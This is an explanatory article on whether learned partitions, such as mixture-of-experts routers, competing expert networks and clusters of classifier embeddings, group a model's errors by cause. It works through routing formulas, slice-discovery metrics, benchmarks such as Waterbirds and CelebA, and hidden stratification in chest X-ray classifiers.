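# What learned routing partitions reveal about hidden groups of model failures

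## What a learned partition is and how to test it against failures

A learned partition divides a model's inputs into groups through training or clustering, without labels that assign each input to a group. Nobody specifies what the groups should mean. For example, some language models contain many sub-networks and learn to send each fragment of text to a few of them. Clustering algorithms group inputs that a classifier represents similarly, and other methods train one model to find the inputs on which another fails.

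Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Part of the model, or a separate system, has sorted the questions into groups, and an auditor wants to know whether the groups explain the errors. One group might contain all the questions on which the model makes a particular mistake, or the groups might follow topic or sentence length and be unrelated to the errors.

The auditor has to distinguish slices from failure types. A slice is a subset of the data, ideally one that a person can describe in words, on which the model does worse than on the whole. A failure type is a set of errors with the same cause. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by relying on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors insert during treatment. Collapsed lungs without a drain form a slice, and the errors caused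 by relying on the drain form a failure type. Some errors in the slice may have a different cause, such as a collapse too small to see, so finding the slice does not establish why the model failed.

### Experts and routers

The best-known learned partitions sit inside mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An expert is one of several sub-networks, each of which processes only some of the inputs, and a router (older papers call it a gate) selects the experts for each input. In language models the input is a token, a word or piece of a word, and the selection happens afresh at every MoE layer. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write out the standard layer. The router multiplies the token's internal representation *x* by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score *h* for each of *N* experts. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The layer keeps the set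 *T* of the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its probability:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp h_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp h_j(x)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the layer computes 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's and does not run the other two. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which brought sparse layers of this kind to large language models, instead selected the top experts first and then applied the softmax. In this example, that would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

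An auditor can read two partitions off such a layer. The probabilities form a soft partition, in which every token belongs to every expert to some degree. The selected experts form a hard partition, though its parts overlap because each token goes to *k* experts. Both partitions divide tokens, whereas errors belong to whole answers. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) reports experiments on OLMoE, an open model with 16 MoE layers, each with 64 experts, of which 8 are active for each token. An answer of 100 tokens therefore leaves a record of 1,600 routing decisions, each a choice among some 4.4 billion possible sets of eight experts. The auditor has to condense that record, for instance into the share of tokens that each expert received, and two ways of condensing it can group the same answers differently.

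### Three pressures that shape a partition

The optimisation can reward low loss, high loss or balanced use of the experts, and what a partition can reveal depends on which of these it rewarded.

The oldest of these pressures is to lower the loss. Shazeer and colleagues trained the router by back-propagation together with the rest of the network, so it learned whatever division of the tokens helped the model predict text. Small networks that compete for training examples work on the same principle. This pressure is only indirectly related to failures. If every expert does equally badly on some inputs, sending them elsewhere does not lower the loss, so training does not push the router to group them.

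Other methods reward high loss, because their purpose is to expose failure. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give every item a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}$$

where *l* is the model's loss on an item, *q* is 1 if the second item of a pair is among the nearest neighbours of the first, and a cap limits the size of the slice. The first sum pulls in items that the model gets badly wrong; the second pulls in items that resemble one another. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) follows a related idea, splitting the training data into two groups so as to maximise variability between them.

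Even use has nothing to do with meaning or with errors. It answers an engineering problem. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router left alone tends to settle on the same few experts: the favoured experts train faster, and the router then favours them more. They added a penalty that grows as the experts' total weights over a batch become unequal. The common form today, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, examine in detail, is

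$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i$$

Here *f* is the share of selections that an expert receives and *p* is its average probability. The value is 1 if all experts are used equally, and 64 if a layer of 64 experts sends everything to one of them.

Qiu and colleagues found that what the experts learn depends on the batch used to compute this loss. Most training software computed it within each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. Those texts often come from a single domain. If they are all computer code, the loss still pushes the router to spread them over every expert, which prevents any expert from specializing in code. Computing the loss over the whole global batch removes that constraint. In their models with micro-batch balancing, no expert took more than 15% of the selections on code or mathematics, whereas with global balancing, many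 experts passed 20% on mathematics. Global balancing also improved the models' predictions. In a control experiment, computing the loss on small random samples from the global batch worked almost as well as using the full batch, so the gain came from the variety of the tokens, not their number.

A second technique adds a bias to each expert's score instead of changing the training loss. The bias rises while the expert is underused, falls while the expert is overused, and affects only which experts are selected. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the global-batch loss, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use bias terms.

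Hou and Yurtsever measured how balancing changes the partition. They took text from seven domains and computed the mutual information between domain and selected expert, which is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions and about 1.95 if the expert always identifies the domain. OLMoE began at 0.141, only 7% of the maximum but far above the 0.0007 they got by shuffling the domain labels. On a mixed corpus, balancing by bias barely reduced the mutual information. After further training on code alone, it fell to 0.074, then rose to about 0.11 when they set the bias to zero without changing the trained weights. An auditor examining the same weights would therefore find a weaker link between experts and domains with the balancing bias on than with it off.

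### Four tests

The first test of a part is coherence, which means that its members share a feature a person can name. Eyuboglu and colleagues require a useful slice to be coherent and the model to perform worse on it. The direct way to test coherence is to show people the items. Researchers who want a number usually start from data with known groups and compute precision at ten, which is the fraction of the ten items belonging most strongly to a discovered slice that come from the known group. Yu and colleagues object that this measure only credits patterns somebody has already annotated. They instead count the nearest-neighbour links between members of the slice, which requires no annotation. However, these links depend on the network that computes the similarities, and items may be close together in that network without sharing anything a person could put into words.

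Error concentration is the degree to which a part's error rate on fresh data exceeds the overall rate. Some definitions use a different baseline. Yu and colleagues compare a slice with the whole population, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with everything outside the slice and, for the trained models in their benchmark, require a gap of ten percentage points. The choice hardly matters for small slices, but it does for large ones. If a slice covers half the data and has an error rate of 15%, against 5% elsewhere, the gap is five points when measured against the whole population and ten when measured against the rest of the data.

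A part full of errors may still mix several causes, so a separate test measures how well the parts match failure types. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) distinguish homogeneity (a slice contains only one failure type) from completeness (one slice contains all failures of a type). They prefer homogeneity because a broad known group may hide several narrower failures, but they concede that this preference favours many small slices. A slice with only one error is perfectly homogeneous but useless to an auditor.

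Their results suggest that high loss is a poor guide to the causes of errors. They tested Spotlight, a method that looks for dense regions of high loss, on four datasets with known error groups. On average, at most 11% of the items in its best-matching slices belonged to the right group, compared with 66% to 95% for their own method. Part of that gap arises because their method sorts only errors, while Spotlight's slices also include correct answers. But Spotlight's precision at ten was also low, never exceeding 25%.

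The last test is to intervene by changing the routing, or the feature that defines the part, and see whether the failure changes. The auditor checks whether errors of one type fall while the others stay the same, and makes an equally large change to other experts for comparison, to rule out general disruption. Konforti and colleagues can intervene directly because their classifiers first predict concepts such as "medium size" and then derive the label from them, so one can overwrite a concept and see whether the label changes. In language models the corresponding step is to reweight the experts, as *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026) does in an attempt to reduce stereotypes. Hou and Yurtsever show that routing can affect performance, since removing the balancing bias after training improved their model's predictions on held-out text. But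 this is an effect on average loss and does not tie the routing to any one kind of error.

A partition could do well on coherence, concentration and match and still fail under intervention. A router may respond to the feature that provokes an error while the error itself arises in another component of the network. In that case, the routing helps detect the error, but changing the routing doesn't fix it.

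### One hundred errors, divided three ways

Suppose the 100 errors in the opening example have two causes. In 40 of them (type A), the model misreads dates by putting the month before the day. In the other 60 (type B), it drops a carry in arithmetic. The auditor knows these causes, which real auditors seldom do, and compares three partitions of the 1,000 answers.

| Partition | Answers in part | Type A errors | Type B errors | Error rate |
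|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 500 | 20 | 30 | 10% |
| | 500 | 20 | 30 | 10% |
| Split 2 | 200 | 38 | 22 | 30% |
| | 800 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Split 3 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| | 800 | 0 | 60 | 7.5% |

Split 1 gives no information about errors, even if one half contains history questions and the other contains science questions. A partition can therefore make sense to people without being evidence about failures.

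Split 2 puts 60% of the errors in a fifth of the answers, so an auditor with time to check only 200 answers should check these. But 22 of the 60 errors there have nothing to do with dates, so someone who noticed the dates and fixed the misreading would leave more than a third of them in place.

Split 3 separates the error types completely, although its worst part has a lower error rate than the worst part of Split 2. The larger part of Split 3 has an error rate below the overall 10%, so by definition it is not a slice, but it contains all the arithmetic errors. A search for high-error groups would find the date problem and miss the arithmetic problem, which is more frequent.

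Two standard measures show the difference. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information, and 1 means a perfect ranking. With each part's error rate as the score, AUROC is 0.5 for Split 1, 0.72 for Split 2 and 0.61 for Split 3. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ by averaging the divergence of each from their midpoint. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence between the distributions of type A and type B errors over the two parts is 0 for Split 1, 0.31 for Split 2 and 1 for Split 3. The two measures therefore rank Splits 2 and 3 in opposite orders. In MoE models, the same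 divergence can compare routing distributions. *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting* uses it at each layer to compare routing on neutral prompts with routing on prompts that mention a demographic group.

Load balancing can also prevent a router from isolating a failure type. A router that has two experts, sends each answer to one expert and must use both equally could not produce Split 3, because each expert must take 500 answers. The closest it could come is to send the 200 date questions to one expert along with 300 others. If the arithmetic errors are spread evenly over the remaining questions, those 300 would include 22 or 23 of them, and the part that looked like a single failure type would become a mixture. Using more experts or loosening the constraint reduces the problem but does not remove it.

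### Fresh data

All of these counts assume that the error rates are real. Suppose instead that somebody deals the 1,000 answers at random into 50 parts of 20, and that every answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong. On average a part contains two errors. The chance that a given part contains five or more, an error rate of at least 25%, is 4.3%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

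$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{50} \approx 0.89$$

So with a meaningless partition, the auditor would still find a group with at least two and a half times the normal error rate in about nine cases out of ten. Twenty new answers from that group would contain two errors on average, the same as twenty from any other group.

Random parts are a mild case because nobody searched for them. A method that is given which answers were wrong can group those answers together and report a part with a 100% error rate. Statisticians call this "double dipping", using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated three versions of it and computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the data had no real structure, the intervals contained the true value 37% of the time for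 the difference between two clusters, 36% for a region found by a regression tree (an algorithm that divides data into regions with similar outcomes), and less than 1% for the highest scorer among many candidates. With strong structure, all three rates were close to 90%, so ordinary intervals are least reliable when a partition reflects little real structure.

Correcting for the number of groups only partly helps. In another of their simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest. Intervals widened by the standard Bonferroni correction contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time in runs where a wrong candidate came out on top by chance. An auditor who reports the worst of 50 groups risks the same error.

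The simplest remedy is to split the sample, finding the groups on one part of the data and counting errors on another. A trained model requires a third set for training, because deep models fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu and colleagues note, which leaves few failures to find there. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit their slices on validation data and then score them on test data. Splitting only works if the partition comes with a rule for assigning new inputs to groups. A router has such a rule built in, while a clustering algorithm that returns only a list of members needs an extra step to assign new inputs.

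### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Researchers can test whether parts match failure types only when the types are already known, so they rely heavily on a few datasets with a known flaw. The flaw is usually a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Three of these datasets took their current form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) and are still used, for instance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

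Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can do well by using the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The misleading feature is gender, since 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). MultiNLI is a language task in which the model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading feature is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Based on the group counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*,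 about 76% of the training examples with such a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all examples.

Combining each label with each value of the misleading feature gives four groups in Waterbirds and CelebA and six in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard models in the usual way and found that their worst-group accuracy was far below their average accuracy.

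| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 implications with a negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the training data, the same models were at least 99.9% accurate even in their worst group, so the problem doesn't show up there. It barely shows up in the average either, because the reported average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points. The worst-group figures are somewhat noisy. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, and if they are the worst group, an accuracy of 41.1% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

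Knowing the groups makes it possible to repair the model. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of the worst group, with strong regularisation to stop them memorising the data, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The researchers then repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender label with lipstick and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 37.8% for an ordinary model under the same regularisation. A partition that only approximates the true groups can therefore be good enough to train on, even if it poorly explains why the model fails.

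The known groups are not failure types either. Konforti and colleagues found that their classifier got about 80% of the landbirds on water right, so a water background alone did not cause the error. In one slice of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the model had wrongly identified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in this dataset are waterbirds. A method that recovered "landbirds on water" exactly would score perfectly on the benchmark but miss this size error. Comparisons across papers also need some care. Konforti and colleagues also use CelebA, but their model predicts sex, and their known error groups are blond men and women with heavy makeup.

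## Small experts that compete for training examples

Mixtures of experts date from around 1990 and were designed to reduce interference between subtasks. A single network that learns several subtasks learns slowly, because adjusting its weights for one subtask disturbs what it has learned about the others. Separate networks avoid this, but only if somebody knows which examples belong to which subtask. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) removed that requirement by making the networks compete for the examples. The paper's loss function is short enough to work through by hand, and it shows when training pushes a router to separate examples and when it doesn't.

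### The competitive loss

Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs and compared the blend with the correct answer. Each expert then has to correct whatever error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the task of all the rest, and many experts end up working on every example. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gate as picking a single expert at random, with probability *p* for each, so that every expert has to produce the whole answer itself. If *L* is half the squared distance between an expert's output and the target, the loss on one example is

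$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-L_i}$$

This loss is low as soon as one expert with a reasonable probability gets close to the target. Each expert's share of responsibility for the example is

$$r_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-L_j}}$$

The shares add up to 1. Statisticians use the same formula in clustering to estimate the probability that an observation belongs to a cluster (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018, *Mixtures of Experts Models*). In those terms, *p* is the prior, which depends only on the input, and *r* is the posterior, which also depends on the correct answer.

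If the gate gives two experts equal probability and their losses on an example are 0.1 and 2.1, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. Training scales each expert's correction by its share. The first expert's output is 0.45 away from the target and the second's is 2.05 away, so training on a plain average of the two losses would correct the worse expert more than four times as strongly. With the shares as weights, the corrections are 0.39 for the better expert and 0.24 for the worse one, so the expert that already does better on the example also improves faster on it. Jacobs and colleagues report that the plain average also works, but less well.

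The gate learns at the same time. Jacobs and Jordan (1991) show in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that training moves the gate's score for each expert in proportion to *r* − *p*, the posterior minus the prior. In the example, this difference is +0.38 for the first expert and −0.38 for the second. When a similar input appears, the first expert starts with a higher probability, takes a larger share and improves further. A small early advantage therefore grows until one expert handles nearly all inputs of a certain kind and the others receive almost no correction from them.

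### Vowels, speakers and payloads

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The inputs were the first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels form two pairs, and the formant values overlap within each pair. The researchers compared mixtures of four or eight experts, each able to draw only one straight boundary, with ordinary networks of similar size.

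The experts divided the task by vowel pair. In the run the paper describes in detail, one expert learned to separate the first pair of vowels, while two others together approximated the slightly curved boundary between the second pair. In every run, only two or three experts stayed active, whether the mixture started with four or eight.

The first published partition of this kind was coherent and sped up learning, but it had no effect on the error rate. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as the ordinary networks (1,124 and 1,083 on average, against 2,209 and 2,435). Every system classified 88% of the training examples and 90% of the test examples correctly. Jacobs and colleagues explain that small shifts in the boundaries hardly affect which examples are misclassified. The errors presumably lie where two vowels overlap, and no expert can distinguish them there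 using only two frequencies.

A follow-up with ten vowels did reduce errors. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) varied the gate's input. When both the gate and the experts received only the formants, the groups tended to follow tongue position, and the four front vowels always went to a single expert. In another version, the experts received the formants and the gate received only an arbitrary code for each speaker. The groups then roughly followed sex and age, which nobody had labelled. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and 18% of the women, another handled 43% of the women and almost nobody else, and a third handled 87% of the children and 29% of the women. Men, women and children produce the same vowel at different frequencies, so each group needs its own mapping from formants to vowels.

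On the training data, the error rate was 13.9% for the mixture that used formants alone and 4.6% for the one that also received the speaker's identity. But the same information improved a single network from 21.8% to 6.2%, so most of the gain came from the speaker's identity rather than from competition. For an auditor, the more important result is that changing the gate's input produced a quite different partition, even though the sounds and the loss were the same.

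Jacobs and Jordan found a similar division with a simulated robot arm that had to move objects of different mass. The gate received the object's identity but not its mass, yet the experts divided the objects into mass categories such as light, medium and heavy. As with the speakers, the experts grouped cases by the function each one required.

### Ten unknown image transformations

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, tested competition on a task where the right partition was known. They altered each image of a handwritten digit in one of ten ways: a shift of four pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of contrast, or added noise. The system received the altered images and a separate set of untouched digits. It had no information about which alteration an image had undergone, how many kinds there were, or what the original looked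 like.

Ten small expert networks each produced a restoration of every image. Another network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish untouched digits from the experts' outputs and scored each restoration. Only the expert with the highest score was trained to do better on that image. This competition is stricter than the 1991 version because the losing experts receive no correction.

In seven runs out of ten, each expert learned to undo exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert covered two alterations and another covered none. Restoring the altered digits raised a standard digit classifier's accuracy from 40% to close to the roughly 99% it achieved on untouched digits. In this experiment the partition matched failure types, because it sorted the inputs by what made them hard for the classifier. But the conditions were favourable, since every image had exactly one alteration,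 every alteration had its own remedy, and learning to undo a shift in one direction does not help with a shift in the opposite direction.

The result also depended on the experts' starting weights. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained every expert to copy its input unchanged, so that all of them started out performing about equally. With random starting weights, only one run in ten gave arguably good results, because one expert could win images of many kinds early on and leave the others unable to catch up. Training the randomly initialized experts five times as long did not help.

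Having too many experts did less harm than having too few. With 16 experts for ten alterations, six never won an image, and the rest restored the digits as well as before. With six experts, the system restored most digits badly, and the classifier's accuracy never exceeded 72%. The groups still made some sense, since one expert took the shifts to the left, down-left and up-left. But an auditor who looked only at the groups might have mistaken these three alterations for a single cause.

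### When a trained mixture recovers hidden clusters

These experiments show that competition can find hidden groups, but they don't show when it is guaranteed to. Earlier proofs of such guarantees covered classification and linear regression. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended them to nonlinear regression, where the model must learn curved functions.

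In this setting, each input comes from one of a fixed number of equally likely clusters, and the inputs in each cluster scatter around its own centre. The target value is the sum of a function specific to the cluster, a weighted function common to all clusters, and noise. The common function's weight differs between clusters, and the weights sum to zero, so the function cancels out when averaged over all the data. With two clusters, for instance, one might add the common function and the other subtract it.

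For a case of this type, Kawata and colleagues prove that a single network practically never picks up the common function, however long it trains. A mixture of experts does. With probability at least 0.99, it brings the average error below any level chosen in advance. For a fixed level, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as

$$d^{\,k-1}$$

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *k* is the information exponent, a measure of how hard it is for gradient descent to start learning a function. This is the same rate that an ordinary network needs to learn one such function on its own.

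The theorem assumes that the cluster centres lie far enough apart for a simple linear router to separate them. The functions must be polynomials of equal difficulty that depend on nearly perpendicular directions in the input, and those directions must be perpendicular to the centres. The mixture needs enough experts that, by chance, at least one starts out slightly aligned with each cluster. Training runs in four separate stages: the experts, then the router, then the experts again from fresh weights, and finally the output weights. Kawata and colleagues also assume, for technical reasons, that certain coefficients keep their sign throughout training. Their loss differs from the 1991 loss, and large models do not train in stages like these.

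The proof explains the order of events, which the experiments of the 1990s did not. At first the experts differ only by chance. Training enlarges these differences until each expert has partly learned the function of one cluster. The router's gradient carries no information about the clusters before that point, so, according to the paper, the experts need a long period of exploration before the router can learn anything useful. A simulation with two clusters and eight experts showed the same sequence.

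Two of the theorem's conditions matter for failures. The clusters need different functions, and the input has to show which cluster it comes from. The theorem doesn't cover a set of errors that meets only one of these conditions. It also doesn't cover a model that still makes many errors, since the guarantee describes a mixture that has learned every cluster almost perfectly.

### Learned groups and class labels

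If the groups follow the functions that inputs need, they should sometimes differ from human categories. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, tested this on 350,000 quick sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. One network compressed each sketch to 32 numbers, and small expert networks redrew it from those numbers. The researchers compared a gate that learned its own routing with one trained to send each class to its own expert.

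Learned routing redrew the sketches more accurately than routing by label, with an error of about 15.7 at best, compared with 16.6. The comparison is not quite even, because the best result used about seven experts and routing by label allows only five. The groups mostly followed the classes (Nikolic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80), but some cats drawn as only a face went to the expert for faces. With 23 active experts, separate experts handled horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils.

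The researchers found that a linear classifier could predict the expert from the compressed sketch 93.4% of the time but the class only 85.1% of the time, which they take as a sign that the learned groups fit the data better. This difference is partly due to the gate choosing the expert from those same 32 numbers. Another result better explains why dividing the data helps. A single expert trained on all five classes had an error of 24.0, while training the same network on each class separately, with the same number of sketches, reduced the average error to 18.4. Training the same network on twenty times as much data gave an error of 17.7, only slightly better than training on each class separately.

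The cats drawn as faces are the ones a classifier would be most likely to call faces, and the router puts them among real faces. If a classifier made that mistake, its errors would be in a part made up mostly of correct answers.

About half of the experts in this study never became active, even though the training loss included a term for balanced use. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) address this collapse in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They divide a layer of an ordinary image classifier into modules, and for each image they keep only the module that responds most strongly and set the rest to zero. As in the models of Shazeer and colleagues, a small early lead reinforces itself, and if one module wins every image in a layer of four, the network loses about three quarters of that layer's capacity. To prevent this, their training loss rewards both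 a clear winner for each image and even use of the modules over each batch.

A network with four modules reached 57.8% accuracy on a set of photographs from 100 classes, against 58.8% for the same network without modules. The mutual information between the class and the winning module was 0.649, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.036 for the same measure on the network without modules. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The modules did not receive class labels directly, but the network as a whole trained on them, so this partition had more help in finding classes than the one for sketches.

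Rossigneux and Haroun then switched off one module at a time. In the second of three hidden layers, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used the missing module and by 11.4 points on the others. This difference of 11 points is weak evidence of specialization, because the same test on the ordinary network gave a difference of 10.6. The contrast is clearer in the third layer, where the difference was about 18 points, compared with 7 in the ordinary network. The second-layer result shows that a module can be linked to particular classes without being much more important to them than an arbitrary block of neurons.

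They also trained a version with the same rewards but kept all the modules active. Its module scores still followed the classes, but the modules did not work reliably on their own, so a partition that makes sense to people need not show where the network does its computation. The 2025 and 2026 studies extend competition to larger datasets and test it more strictly than the early papers did. Their main measures still relate experts to classes or to overall performance, and neither study tests whether errors of one type gather in one part.

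### Errors that every expert makes

Part of the answer follows directly from the responsibility formula. In the table below, two experts start with equal probability, and the last column shows the push on the gate's score for the first expert.

| Loss of expert 1 | Loss of expert 2 | Loss of the mixture | Shares | Push on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.88 and 0.12 | +0.38 |
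| 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.57 | 0.88 and 0.12 | +0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

The shares depend only on the differences between the experts' losses, because adding the same amount to every loss multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor. The gate therefore learns to send an input to the first expert just as firmly when that expert does badly as when it does well, provided the second is worse by the same margin. When the losses are equal, the gate learns nothing from the input, whether both experts are right or both are wrong. This holds even when the starting probabilities are unequal, because equal losses leave each share equal to its prior. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008), a teaching handout, gives the general rule that the gate's gradient is zero when prior and posterior are equal.

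Competition therefore separates inputs that need different functions, but it provides no basis for separating inputs that every expert gets equally wrong. Suppose that all the experts misread dates, as in the example of the 100 errors. Date questions would then be grouped by their other features, so those about history would go with other history questions and those about contracts with other contract questions. The errors might still end up together if the date questions were similar in some other way, but not because of the misreading.

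A tie may not last. When two experts both get an input wrong, they both keep learning from it at half strength, and if one improves faster, their shares become unequal and competition begins. The vowel experiment started this way, with every expert moving toward the same compromise boundary before they diverged. Shared failures persist when no expert can learn to correct them, for example because the input lacks the necessary information or the experts are too small. Errors in the training answers are even harder to detect. If the training data repeat a misconception, experts that reproduce it have a low loss, and the example looks like the third row of the table.

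Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave almost the same. Losses of 3.0 and 3.2 give shares of 0.55 and 0.45, and a push of only 0.05, which other inputs can easily outweigh. The same difficulty arises in theory. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions according to which expert comes closest to the truth, and has to break ties arbitrarily, by giving the input to the lowest-numbered expert. Where two experts are nearly equal, a small change in either one can change the label.

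He and colleagues also show that a mixture's error is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One is the error that remains even when every input goes to its best expert, and the other is the error from sending inputs to the wrong expert. With a small mixture, an auditor can tell these apart by running every expert on each input the mixture got wrong. If another expert gets the answer right, the routing is at fault and changing it can fix the error. If none does, sending the input to a different expert won't help, although He and colleagues show that a blend of two experts is sometimes more accurate than any single one.

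The losses contain information that the shares discard. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that when there are too few experts, images with an alteration that no expert has learned to undo receive a poor score from every expert. Each of these images is still assigned to a winning expert, so the assignments alone do not reveal the problem, but an auditor can find the images by also recording the winning score.

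## Clustering a classifier's representations and errors

An auditor can also form groups after training by clustering the inputs of a classifier that has no experts or router. The classifier converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and inputs that it processes alike usually have embeddings that are close together. Unlike competition between experts, clustering can use the classifier's errors as data.

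### Hidden stratification

Much of this work started from a problem in medical imaging. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and a model can recognise some kinds much better than others without anyone noticing. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) called this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance and harm patients.

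Their main example is the collapsed lungs and chest drains described earlier. They examined a public classifier for a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. Patients with a drain were already being treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

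Hidden groups of failures also have causes other than misleading cues. Another classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in a less common location.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether an algorithm could have replaced the radiologist. They applied k-means, which divides points into *k* clusters around *k* centres, to the classifier's representations of the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster, so the clusters nearly reproduced the radiologist's finding. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on abnormalities overall (0.76 against 0.91), yet the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

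*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures often don't correspond to the patient data developers have, so grouping errors by age or sex may not reveal them.

### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes GEORGE, a method first presented in 2020 for measuring and reducing hidden stratification. GEORGE first trains an ordinary classifier on the available labels, such as benign and malignant. It then takes each image's representation from the layer before the output, compresses it to one or two numbers, and clusters each class separately. It tries two to ten clusters per class and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. When it compresses the representations to two numbers, it also splits each cluster into five to catch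 small groups, and keeps the pieces that are more distinct than the cluster they came from.

In the last step, GEORGE treats the clusters as if they were known groups. It trains a new classifier to minimise the loss on the worst cluster, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the true groups, and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation data.

Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect failures to show up in the clusters. A classifier's prediction depends only on the embedding. If two subgroups of a class had identical distributions of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means that the distributions differ. But they may still overlap heavily. A gap of 20 points requires only that 20% of each distribution lie outside the overlap. If the subgroups are equal in size, even the best rule for telling them apart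 by their embeddings might then be right only 60% of the time.

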